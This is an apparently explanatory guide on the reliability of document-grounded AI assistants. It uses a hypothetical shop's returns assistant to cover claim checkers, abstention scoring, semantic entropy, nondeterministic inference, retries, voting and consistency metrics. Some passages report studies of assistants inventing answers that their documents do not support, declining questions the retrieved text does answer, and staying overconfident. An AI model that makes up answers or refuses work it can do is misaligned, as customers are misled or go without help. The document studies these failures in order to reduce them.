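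The choice of checker can change which claims are kept, even when the checkers' overall scores agree. Chaganti scored 9,226 claims with two small checkers, one of them HHEM. Each rated about half the claims as supported, but the two disagreed on a quarter of the 9,226. Vectara's own *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that both specialized detectors and large models used as judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately.

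### When the drafting model checks itself

The model that drafts an answer can also check it. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues have a model draft an answer, write questions that test its facts, answer them separately and then revise the draft. Answering the questions without the draft in view makes the model less likely to repeat its mistakes. But if it answers from memory, it only checks the draft against what it learned in training. To check that a cited page supports a claim, the model has to reread the passage.

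Even then, it may misread the passage in the same way twice. Suppose a checker normally catches 80 of 100 unsupported claims. If 50 of the 100 come from misreadings it shares with the drafter, it catches none of them and perhaps 80% of the other 50, so 40 in total instead of 80. Vectara calls this an "echo chamber" and gives it as a reason to use HHEM rather than a large model similar to the drafter, but doesn't present a measurement of the effect.

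A separate checker may not be independent either. MiniCheck learned from examples that GPT-4 wrote and screened, so it may miss some of the same errors that GPT-4 misses. The practical test is to count how many of the drafter's known errors the checker catches.

It is safer to have ordinary software fetch the source passage and give it to the checker every time than to rely on a model to look it up. Shi and colleagues found that commercial assistants did not reliably search even when explicitly told to.

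### Catches, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose Brindle's assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. The checker catches 80 of these and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 supported ones. If Brindle deletes all 125 flagged claims, it loses 45 supported claims, but the share of unsupported claims falls from 10% to 2.3% (20 of the remaining 875).

Raising the score a claim needs to pass catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more good ones. The middle row below is the case just described, and the other two rows are invented to show the pattern.

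| Score needed to pass | Unsupported claims caught | Good claims lost | Claims left | Unsupported among those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 15 | 925 | 40 (4.3%) |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 875 | 20 (2.3%) |
| 0.7 | 92 | 150 | 758 | 8 (1.1%) |

Raising the setting from 0.3 to 0.5 removes 20 more unsupported claims and 30 more good ones, or 1.5 good claims for each unsupported one. Raising it again to 0.7 removes only 12 more unsupported claims and 105 more good ones, or almost nine for each. The 0.7 setting is better if an unsupported claim does ten times as much harm as the loss of a good one, but 0.5 is better if it does five times as much.

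The choice also depends on how good the drafts are. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were unsupported, a checker with the same rates would catch eight and wrongly flag about 50, so about six in seven flags would be mistakes. A team that improves its retrieval should therefore reconsider its threshold, because deleting flagged claims may now do more harm than good.

Counting the claims that the checker wrongly deletes can understate the damage. If it deletes an exception for clearance goods, every remaining claim has support, but the answer misinforms a customer with a clearance drill. Brindle could reduce this risk by redrafting the whole answer after a deletion, or by sending flagged exceptions to a person.

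Chaganti compared three ways of handling weak claims in short briefs from the small laptop model: deleting them, rewriting them and attaching other sources to them. All three raised the share of cited claims with support from 44% to 66–69%, but lowered the share of expected papers that the briefs cited from 39% to 27–30%. Rewriting kept slightly more of the papers, and deleting gave slightly better support.

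The threshold also affects reported results. When Chaganti raised it from 0.3 to 0.7, the share of claims counted as supported in one set of longer briefs fell from 67% to 49%, with no change to the briefs. A team that reports its checker's pass rate as a measure of quality also needs to correct for the checker's mistakes.

### What the check costs

The number of checks grows quickly with the number of claims and documents. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which biographies of 110 to 150 words each contained 26 to 41 claims. Comparing every claim with five documents took 130 to 205 checks per biography. Checking only the cited passage would cut that to 26 to 41 if each claim had one citation.

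For Brindle, suppose an answer makes five claims and each check sends 400 tokens to a large model. Shi and colleagues list GPT-5.2 at $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens. At those prices, checking an answer with a ten-token verdict on each claim costs about 0.4 cents, or $42 for 10,000 answers. If the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, checking 10,000 answers costs $392. Human review costs far more. Seo and colleagues' annotators spent about four minutes on each difficult example, and at that pace the 125 flagged claims would take more than eight hours.

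In a chat window, the delay from checking may matter more than the cost. The checks can run in parallel, so five need not take five times as long as one. *Token-Level Truth*, a post from vLLM, a project that makes software for running language models, aims to check answers against tool results, such as those from Brindle's order lookup, within milliseconds. But many assistants display text as the model writes it, and a checker can't judge a sentence before it is complete. Brindle would have to hold back each sentence until it passed, or the whole answer if deleting a claim could change the meaning of the rest. Any rewritten claim must then be checked too, so the shop also has to limit how many times the assistant may try again.

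## Declining to answer when the evidence is weak

Rechecking a draft doesn't help if the documents contain no answer. Suppose a customer asks Brindle's assistant whether she can return a drill she won in a prize draw, and none of the shop's three documents mentions prizes. The assistant should decline and perhaps pass her to a person, but a language model may well make up a plausible rule instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this behaviour to how developers score models.

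### Why most tests reward guessing

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" less credit than an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training methods and models, so the pressure to guess continues throughout development.

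The paper also explains why models have gaps in their knowledge. A model can learn spelling from patterns in text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after its first stage of training. Retrieval can supply many missing facts, but when the search fails, the usual scoring still rewards guessing over declining to answer.

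The peer-reviewed paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions asked for a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

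### Putting a price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% likely loses 0.6. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the later version.)

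Exams have long used negative marking. The proposal is new in telling the model the penalty and in changing the established benchmarks rather than adding a separate test for hallucination, which developers can ignore.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined if they didn't. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, however, the safeguard raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it improved the other three models' scores too. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining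 every question.

The proposal has limits that its authors acknowledge. Real users rarely state a threshold, and the harm from an error depends on the subject. A wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Scoring answers as right, wrong or declined also doesn't account for "I would guess 30 days", or for a long answer with one false claim. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a penalty gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its own chance of being right.

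Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own benchmark tests, instead discourages models from declining to answer in SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of these when given only the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch has added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test", which reduced the share of questions declined from an average of 15% to under 1%. This makes sense for measuring what models know, because a model's caution no longer hides its knowledge. But the scores can't show whether a model would decline when it should.

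### Models often ignore the threshold

Later experiments suggest that stating a threshold is not enough. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold t set at 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed that share by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models declined fewer questions at the higher threshold. A team that saw only the jump to 91% could wrongly conclude that the models were following the threshold.

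The models' decisions about whether to answer barely depended on the threshold even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was right, so poor estimates of that probability don't fully explain the problem. Training helped only partly. One model, trained to decline at two thresholds, answered 1% of questions at t = 0.75, but about 93% when the prompt also included "Keep your reply to a few words."

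Wording can matter for larger models too. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 at most thresholds. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them made the model decline more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%, where it should always decline. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the rewards and penalties in an existing model's prompt, as a measure for deployed products. According to Moon's summary, models responded much more to the reward for declining than to the penalty for errors.

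A product can instead apply the threshold outside the model. The assistant produces an answer and a confidence score, and ordinary software withholds the answer if the score is too low. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers shown, but the method depends on how well the score predicts whether an answer is correct.

### Signals that an answer may be wrong

The simplest signal is the confidence a model states when asked. The small models in Moon's tests tended to report confidence close to 100%, which is little help in deciding which answers to withhold. Moon also asked each model, in a fresh chat, whether its earlier answer was correct, and read the probability it assigned to "yes". These probabilities also had to be corrected using questions with known answers.

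With uncorrected probabilities from one 7-billion-parameter model, the system lost 0.89 points per question at t = 0.75. Correcting the probabilities with 100 marked questions cut the loss to 0.04. With 200 marked questions the system gained 0.02 points per question, and with 2,540 it gained 0.04. The correction may not carry over to other material. When Moon fitted it on trivia questions and applied it to a set that included many obscure subjects, the models on average scored worse at the same threshold than if they had declined every question. Brindle would therefore need to mark a few hundred of its own customers' questions by hand.

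Asking a model the same question repeatedly provides another signal, as in the two-answer safeguard, because a model that is making up a date may give a different one each time. But some answers, such as "30 days" and "a month, roughly", differ in wording but hardly in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem.

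Their method samples several answers to the same question, typically ten. A model then compares the answers in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. The method adds up the probability of each group, for which a simpler version uses the group's share of the answers. Finally it computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of group i. Suppose five of ten answers to the drill question mean 30 days, three mean 60 and two mean 14. Then H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03. If all ten mean 30 days, H is 0, even if no two use the same words. Counting each wording separately would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. The assistant declines when H exceeds a limit that the developer has chosen from test questions.

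Sampling ten answers and comparing them takes much more computation than producing one. The same research group later trained small classifiers, called semantic entropy probes, to estimate the entropy from a model's internal activations while it produces a single answer. No version of the method catches an error that the model repeats. If Brindle's search always returns the outdated policy, all ten answers may be "60 days", which gives an entropy of zero.

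Retrieval results can also be a sign of weak evidence, for instance when no passage scores well or when the passages conflict. But a search normally returns its closest matches whether or not they contain the answer. Brindle's returns policy would score well for the prize drill question because the question is about returning a drill. The assistant therefore needs to check whether the passages answer the question as well as resemble it.

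*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested how products that answer questions from documents behave when the documents lack the answer. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 questions, including 18 questions the documents could not answer, and ran the test three times. Google's product answered the unanswerable questions in 53 of 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 9. The researchers had instructed Google's and OpenAI's products to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but the instruction never reached CustomGPT.ai's product.

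Of Google's 53 answers, 33 were factually correct, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. An ordinary accuracy test would count these answers as correct, but the same behaviour would be dangerous with private documents the model has learned nothing about. The test is small, and Google's entry used a lighter model with minimal reasoning. CustomGPT.ai's product was sometimes too cautious. It declined 11.1% of all questions, although the documents lacked answers to only 1.8%. In pilot runs, about a third of its failures occurred because it refused to answer when the retrieved text contained the answer.

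### Calibration is not the same as telling right from wrong

To choose which answers to withhold, an assistant needs confidence scores that are higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones. This property is called discrimination, and good calibration doesn't guarantee it.

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence differs from actual accuracy. The usual calculation groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower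 is better.

Suppose three assistants each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| C | 95% on the 70 right answers, 85% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

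Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding when to decline because every answer has the same score of 70%. Any threshold would either keep all its answers or reject them all. Assistant C is badly overconfident when it is wrong, yet a threshold of 90% would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer could correct C's scores using marked examples, but this wouldn't help with A, because its answers would still all have the same score.

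The Brier score reflects both properties, and here it ranks C slightly below A. It is still useful in training, because a model minimizes its expected Brier score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 100% gives 0.30. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models with a reward for correctness minus the squared difference between stated confidence and correctness. The model then declines to answer when its stated confidence falls below a chosen threshold.

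A well-calibrated model can still give bad answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is wrong every time has no calibration error if its stated confidence is always 0%.

### Fewer errors at the cost of fewer answers

Suppose Brindle runs two versions of its assistant on the same 1,000 questions. The old version answers all of them and gets 700 right and 300 wrong. The new one declines 250 and gets 600 right and 150 wrong. Wrong answers have halved, and the error rate among answered questions has fallen from 30% to 20%. But coverage has fallen from 100% to 75%, and customers get 100 fewer right answers.

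Suppose a right answer scores 1, a declined question 0, and a wrong answer −c. The old version then scores 700 − 300c and the new one 600 − 150c. The new version scores higher only if 150c is greater than 100, which means the penalty for a wrong answer must be more than two thirds of the credit for a right one. At c = 0.5, the old version scores higher, 550 to 525. At c = 3, the old version scores −200 and the new one 150.

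If the new version differs only in what it declines, the old version would have got 100 of the 250 declined questions right and 150 wrong. Withholding answers that are 40% likely to be right is worthwhile when the threshold is above 40%. This is equivalent to a penalty above two thirds, since a threshold of 0.4 corresponds to a penalty of 0.4/0.6. The selection was better than declining 250 questions at random, which would have left about 525 right and 225 wrong, with the error rate still at 30%.

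Declined questions usually make work for a shop's staff. If each one takes staff time worth a tenth of a right answer, the new version loses another 25 points, and it beats the old version only if each wrong answer loses the shop more than 0.83 points. Brindle should also let the old version decline the 250 questions it is least certain about. If this gives the same 600 right and 150 wrong, the shop could have had the same improvement by setting a confidence threshold on the old version.

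### What current benchmarks show

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers but not declining to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AA-Omniscience*. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. In early results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the leader, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

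At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy and lowered most models' scores, so the old and new scores aren't directly comparable. The rise since 2025 is probably real, however, because the revision would have reduced it.

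The top-scoring models took different approaches. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and declined or only partly answered the remaining 37% or so. By the same arithmetic as for Brindle, Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 0.54 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

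Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but was not among the top three on net score. A model can have a low rate because it often declines to answer. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, was listed as the best at 1%.

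Brindle's new version would count as an improvement on some published measures but not on others. Google scores SimpleQA Verified by the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, as Epoch AI reports it | 70% | 60% |
| Google's score for SimpleQA Verified | 0.70 | 0.69 |
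| Net score on AA-Omniscience | 40 | 45 |
| Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience | 100% | 37.5% |

The old version scores better on the first two measures and the new one on the last two, so a developer could report the same change as a setback or a large gain. Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers would let each buyer decide how heavily to penalise errors.

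## Getting the same result on repeated runs and when tools fail

The counts for Brindle's two versions came from asking each of the 1,000 questions once. If the shop asked them again the next day, some answers would probably change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The order lookup might also be down that day, and the result would then depend on how the assistant handles the failure.

### Why the same question gets different answers

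A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, with both returns policies in its input, Brindle's model gives "30" a probability of 70% and "60" a probability of 30%. Three in ten customers would read the wrong number. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities and rescales them, so 70 to 30 becomes about 84 to 16. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so every customer should read 30.

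Answers vary even at temperature zero. In a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab reports giving a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

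Differences between repeated runs start with rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model computes its probabilities from a huge number of sums, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher.

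Thinking Machines Lab attributes differences between repeated runs to batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together, which depends on how busy the service is. The programs that do the arithmetic, known as kernels, split long sums differently for small and large batches to keep the chip fully occupied. A Brindle customer could therefore get a different answer because more people were using the model at that moment, even though nothing from their questions enters hers. Engineers often blame parallel processing instead, since a chip's many cores might finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics chip gives identical results every time.

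The remedy is to write kernels that add in the same order at every batch size. For example, a server might normally split a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens into four parts of 250, or into more or fewer equal parts depending on how many cores it has to fill. The new kernels always use parts of 256, leaving 232 for the last part in this case. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

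The fix slows text generation. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, built on the same work later that month.

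Identical answers still require the same input, hardware and software. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics chips can change the responses. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning. A business that buys access to a provider's model generally can't replace the kernels, so it depends on the provider for this fix.

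Answers can also vary because the provider updates the model without changing its name, or because search results change when a site edits a page or Brindle rebuilds its index. Some of these changes should alter the answer, such as a new returns policy that allows a different number of days. To trace an unwanted change, Brindle can rerun the question several times with the passages saved from the first run. If the answers agree, the search probably caused the change, but if they still vary, the cause is the model or its settings.

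### Fixed versions and formats

Many providers let developers request a dated version of a model, so they can test an update before it reaches customers. Providers eventually retire old versions, so this only postpones the change.

A fixed output format removes some of the variation in wording. The model fills in fields, such as the number of days and the policy's identifier, and ordinary software rejects a reply that has "about a month" where a number belongs. The software can then use the fields to build the same sentence for every customer. Pan and colleagues recommend structured outputs and validation for systems that are sensitive to small changes in wording or format. The model can still enter a wrong number in the correct format, such as 60 days instead of 30.

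### When a tool fails

Suppose the assistant needs a delivery date from Brindle's order lookup, and the lookup doesn't respond. A time limit keeps the assistant from waiting indefinitely, and a second attempt often works because many faults are brief. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all three of three attempts will fail about once in 1,000 times.

During an outage, however, every attempt fails, and repeated requests from all the open chats can keep an overloaded system from recovering. Developers therefore limit the number of retries and wait longer before each one. They may also add a circuit breaker, which stops all calls to a failing tool for a while. Pan and colleagues list unlimited retries among the ways an agent can fail even when each of its outputs looks plausible.

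Retrying is riskier when the tool changes something. Suppose the assistant requests an $80 refund and the payment system pays it, but the confirmation gets lost, so the assistant receives only a timeout error. If it sends the request again, the customer may receive $160. Engineers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Brindle can make refunds idempotent by attaching a unique reference to each one, so that the payment system recognizes a repeated request and returns the original result without paying again. Ordinary software should create and store the reference, because a model that restarts the task might create a new one.

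If the retries fail, the assistant needs a fallback, such as a second search index, a different model or a member of staff. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a research assistant whose search tool returns an error. A robust assistant tries another search engine and mentions in its report that a source was unavailable, whereas a brittle one may treat the error as "no results found" or make up results.

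Brindle's assistant would make the same mistake if it told a customer that she had no order when the lookup was down. The lookup should therefore return different messages for "no such order" and "service unavailable". Brindle should also test any backup model on the same questions as the main one, since the backup may answer them differently.

### Voting among several runs

An assistant can also answer a question several times and return the most common answer. If each of three runs has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

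0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

Voting thus raises accuracy from 80% to 89.6% at three times the cost. Five runs would raise it to 94.2%.

The gain depends on the runs making different mistakes. If they all make the same ones, for example because each receives the outdated policy, the majority is still right only 80% of the time. Using several models may not solve this, because language models often share training data and tend to fail together, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. Pan and colleagues cite research in which agents built on the same model failed together so often that calculations assuming independent failures were invalid.

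Voting also lowers accuracy on questions that the assistant usually gets wrong. If each run has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of three runs is right only 35% of the time. Suppose half of Brindle's questions have a 90% chance of being answered correctly on each run and the other half have a 40% chance. Voting would raise average accuracy only from 65% to 66%, because losses on the hard half would offset two thirds of the gains on the easy half.

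The vote also has to come before any action. If three runs each issued a refund, the customer would get three refunds. Each run should therefore only propose an action, and ordinary software should carry out the winning proposal once.

### Measuring consistency

You can't tell from average accuracy whether voting would help, because it doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. An assistant that always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20 has the same average accuracy as one with an 80% chance of success on every task, but voting could help only the second.

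| Measure | Steady assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Success on all five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Success on at least one of five runs | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Correct majority among three runs | 80% | 89.6% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

If p is the chance of success on a task and the runs are independent, the chance of success on all k runs is pᵏ. The score for the whole test is the average of pᵏ over all tasks. Pan and colleagues would also require each successful run to leave stored data correct and cause no unwanted side effects. Counting a task as passed when at least one run succeeds can make an erratic assistant look almost perfect, but that score is of little use to a customer who asks only once.

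Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency score is based on variance. A result that is either success or failure has a variance of p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²,

and the score is the average of this value over all tasks. For the erratic assistant, it is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36.

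Testing an assistant with only a few runs per task makes it look more consistent than it is. The erratic assistant will sometimes succeed five times in a row by luck, so its expected score from five runs per task is 0.49 instead of 0.36. With 50 runs per task, the expected score is about 0.37.

The score also depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. The true score can't fall below 0.36 for an assistant with an average accuracy of 80% or 20%, but it can fall to 0 at 50%. A weak assistant can score well by failing every time. In June 2026, Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a leaderboard for one of the study's two benchmarks, listed a score of 0.72 for an agent that solved 20% of tasks and 0.64 for one that solved 75%. If both scores come from five runs per task, correcting for luck would lower them to about 0.65 and 0.55.

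### Fifteen models on repeated tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used all 165 tasks from a public part of GAIA. These tasks have short, exact answers and require steps such as searching the web, reading files or running code. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulate customer service and succeed only if the final booking database matches the expected one. They excluded the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

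Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Reasoning models kept their default settings, so random sampling may account for some of their variation. GPT-4o reworded each task five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. For example, it turned a formal question about the population of France's capital into "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower? (most recent census)".

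The team also changed the names and formats of data in the tasks and tools, and injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, with a probability of 0.2 per call. After each task, it asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Reliability improved slightly overall, mostly on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and models often failed tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions each time but in a different order. The amount of computation also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which makes costs hard to predict.

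Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also have scored higher on consistency by failing the same tasks every time.

Rewording a task affected the models more than faults in their tools did. Most leading models coped with rewording on the customer-service tasks, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA. The researchers' explanation is that a booking system allows only a few valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can lead to a completely different search.

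Most models came close to the maximum score for tolerating faults, but the test was milder than its 20% fault rate suggests. According to the published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, so only 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of calls return a fault to the model. A task with ten calls has about a 19% chance of including at least one such fault. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that the models can handle tool errors by themselves. Pan and colleagues cite separate experiments with deliberately broken web connections, in which reliability depended on the software around an agent as well as on its model.

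### Better calibration, but few warnings of failure

Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. But on the customer-service tasks, the paper's detailed plots show that every model was severely overconfident, and newer Claude models were only modestly better.

Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, improved somewhat on the customer-service tasks but stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Despite these trends, most models still had some ability to pick out their failures on GAIA and almost none on the customer-service tasks. On the customer-service tasks, withholding the least confident results would have worked better than withholding results at random only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and only modestly. An assistant that issues refunds therefore needs safeguards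 besides a threshold on its stated confidence.

GPT-4o judged the customer service transcripts and flagged fewer rule violations by newer models. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. The researchers kept these results out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but disastrous error.

### How much weight the overall score can bear

The study covers only two benchmarks, one of them with just 26 tasks. It uses a single harness for each, and another harness could give different results. It also sets the temperature to zero, which may overstate the consistency of products that run at a higher setting. Readers of an earlier preprint found a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation, which the team has since corrected.

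The combined score is more debatable. It weights consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and outcome consistency is one of three equal parts of the consistency score. Whether an agent succeeds every time therefore determines only one ninth of its overall reliability. On the June leaderboard, the agent that solved 20% of tasks had an overall reliability of 0.76, close to the 0.80 of the agent that solved 75%.

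Tolerance of faults and tolerance of changed formats together make up another two ninths of the overall score. Most models were already near the maximum on both, so these parts had little room to rise. Some of the slow growth in the overall score therefore comes from how the researchers built it. The separate findings on outcome consistency and discrimination are stronger evidence that progress has been uneven.

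A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, raised related objections to an earlier version of the paper, which covered 14 models. The reviewer said the paper offers little guidance on choosing weights, even though harmful errors matter more than unpredictable costs in some fields, such as financial services. The reviewer also questioned the paper's reliance on self-reported confidence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that other methods need internal probabilities, which users of commercial models usually can't see. They also accept that some products need different weights, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would not be much use.

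### Whether greater capability would be enough

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability still needs its own measures, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. They accept that these measures would be redundant for an assistant that is always right, since it would also be perfectly consistent and could state 100% confidence every time without being overconfident.

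The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. At 80% accuracy, success on all five runs can range from 33% to 80%, depending on how the failures are spread. At 95% the range is 77% to 95%, and at 99% it is only 95% to 99%. A shop whose assistant is 95% accurate would still want to know where in that range it falls, especially if the assistant issues refunds without human approval. These ranges apply only to repeated runs of the same task in the same words. A model that is 95% accurate on a benchmark's own wording could do much worse on a customer's hastily typed question.

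## Whether readers check the sources they are shown

Brindle's customer is the last person who can catch a wrong answer before she acts on it. If the assistant tells her she has 60 days and links to the 2024 policy, the link helps her catch the error only if she opens it and notices the date. Otherwise, a checker has to catch the error before the answer appears.

*Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond when chatbots get things wrong. It separates three responses that studies often conflate: skepticism (recognizing that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (using a source to check it) and reliance (using the answer in a decision). A customer who is told they have 60 days to return the drill may doubt the answer but be too busy to check, and send the drill back on day 45 anyway. Another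 may open the 2024 policy, find 60 days there, and rely on the wrong answer with more confidence. A survey about trust, a count of clicks on sources and a record of what customers did can therefore give different results.

### Ways to show a source

The simplest display is a list of links at the end of the answer. It keeps the text uncluttered, but the customer has to work out which link belongs to which claim. With a link after each claim, she only has to find the right line in the policy. If the assistant puts the quoted passage beside the claim, she can compare the two without leaving the page. A link that opens the policy with the relevant sentence highlighted takes a click, but it also shows the surrounding text, which may include an exception for clearance goods. The assistant can also mark any claim that its checker couldn't support.

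*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) catalogued how nine assistants displayed references in July 2025. All nine put references within the text, six also used a sidebar, and five added a list at the bottom. Seven showed a preview when the user hovered over a reference.

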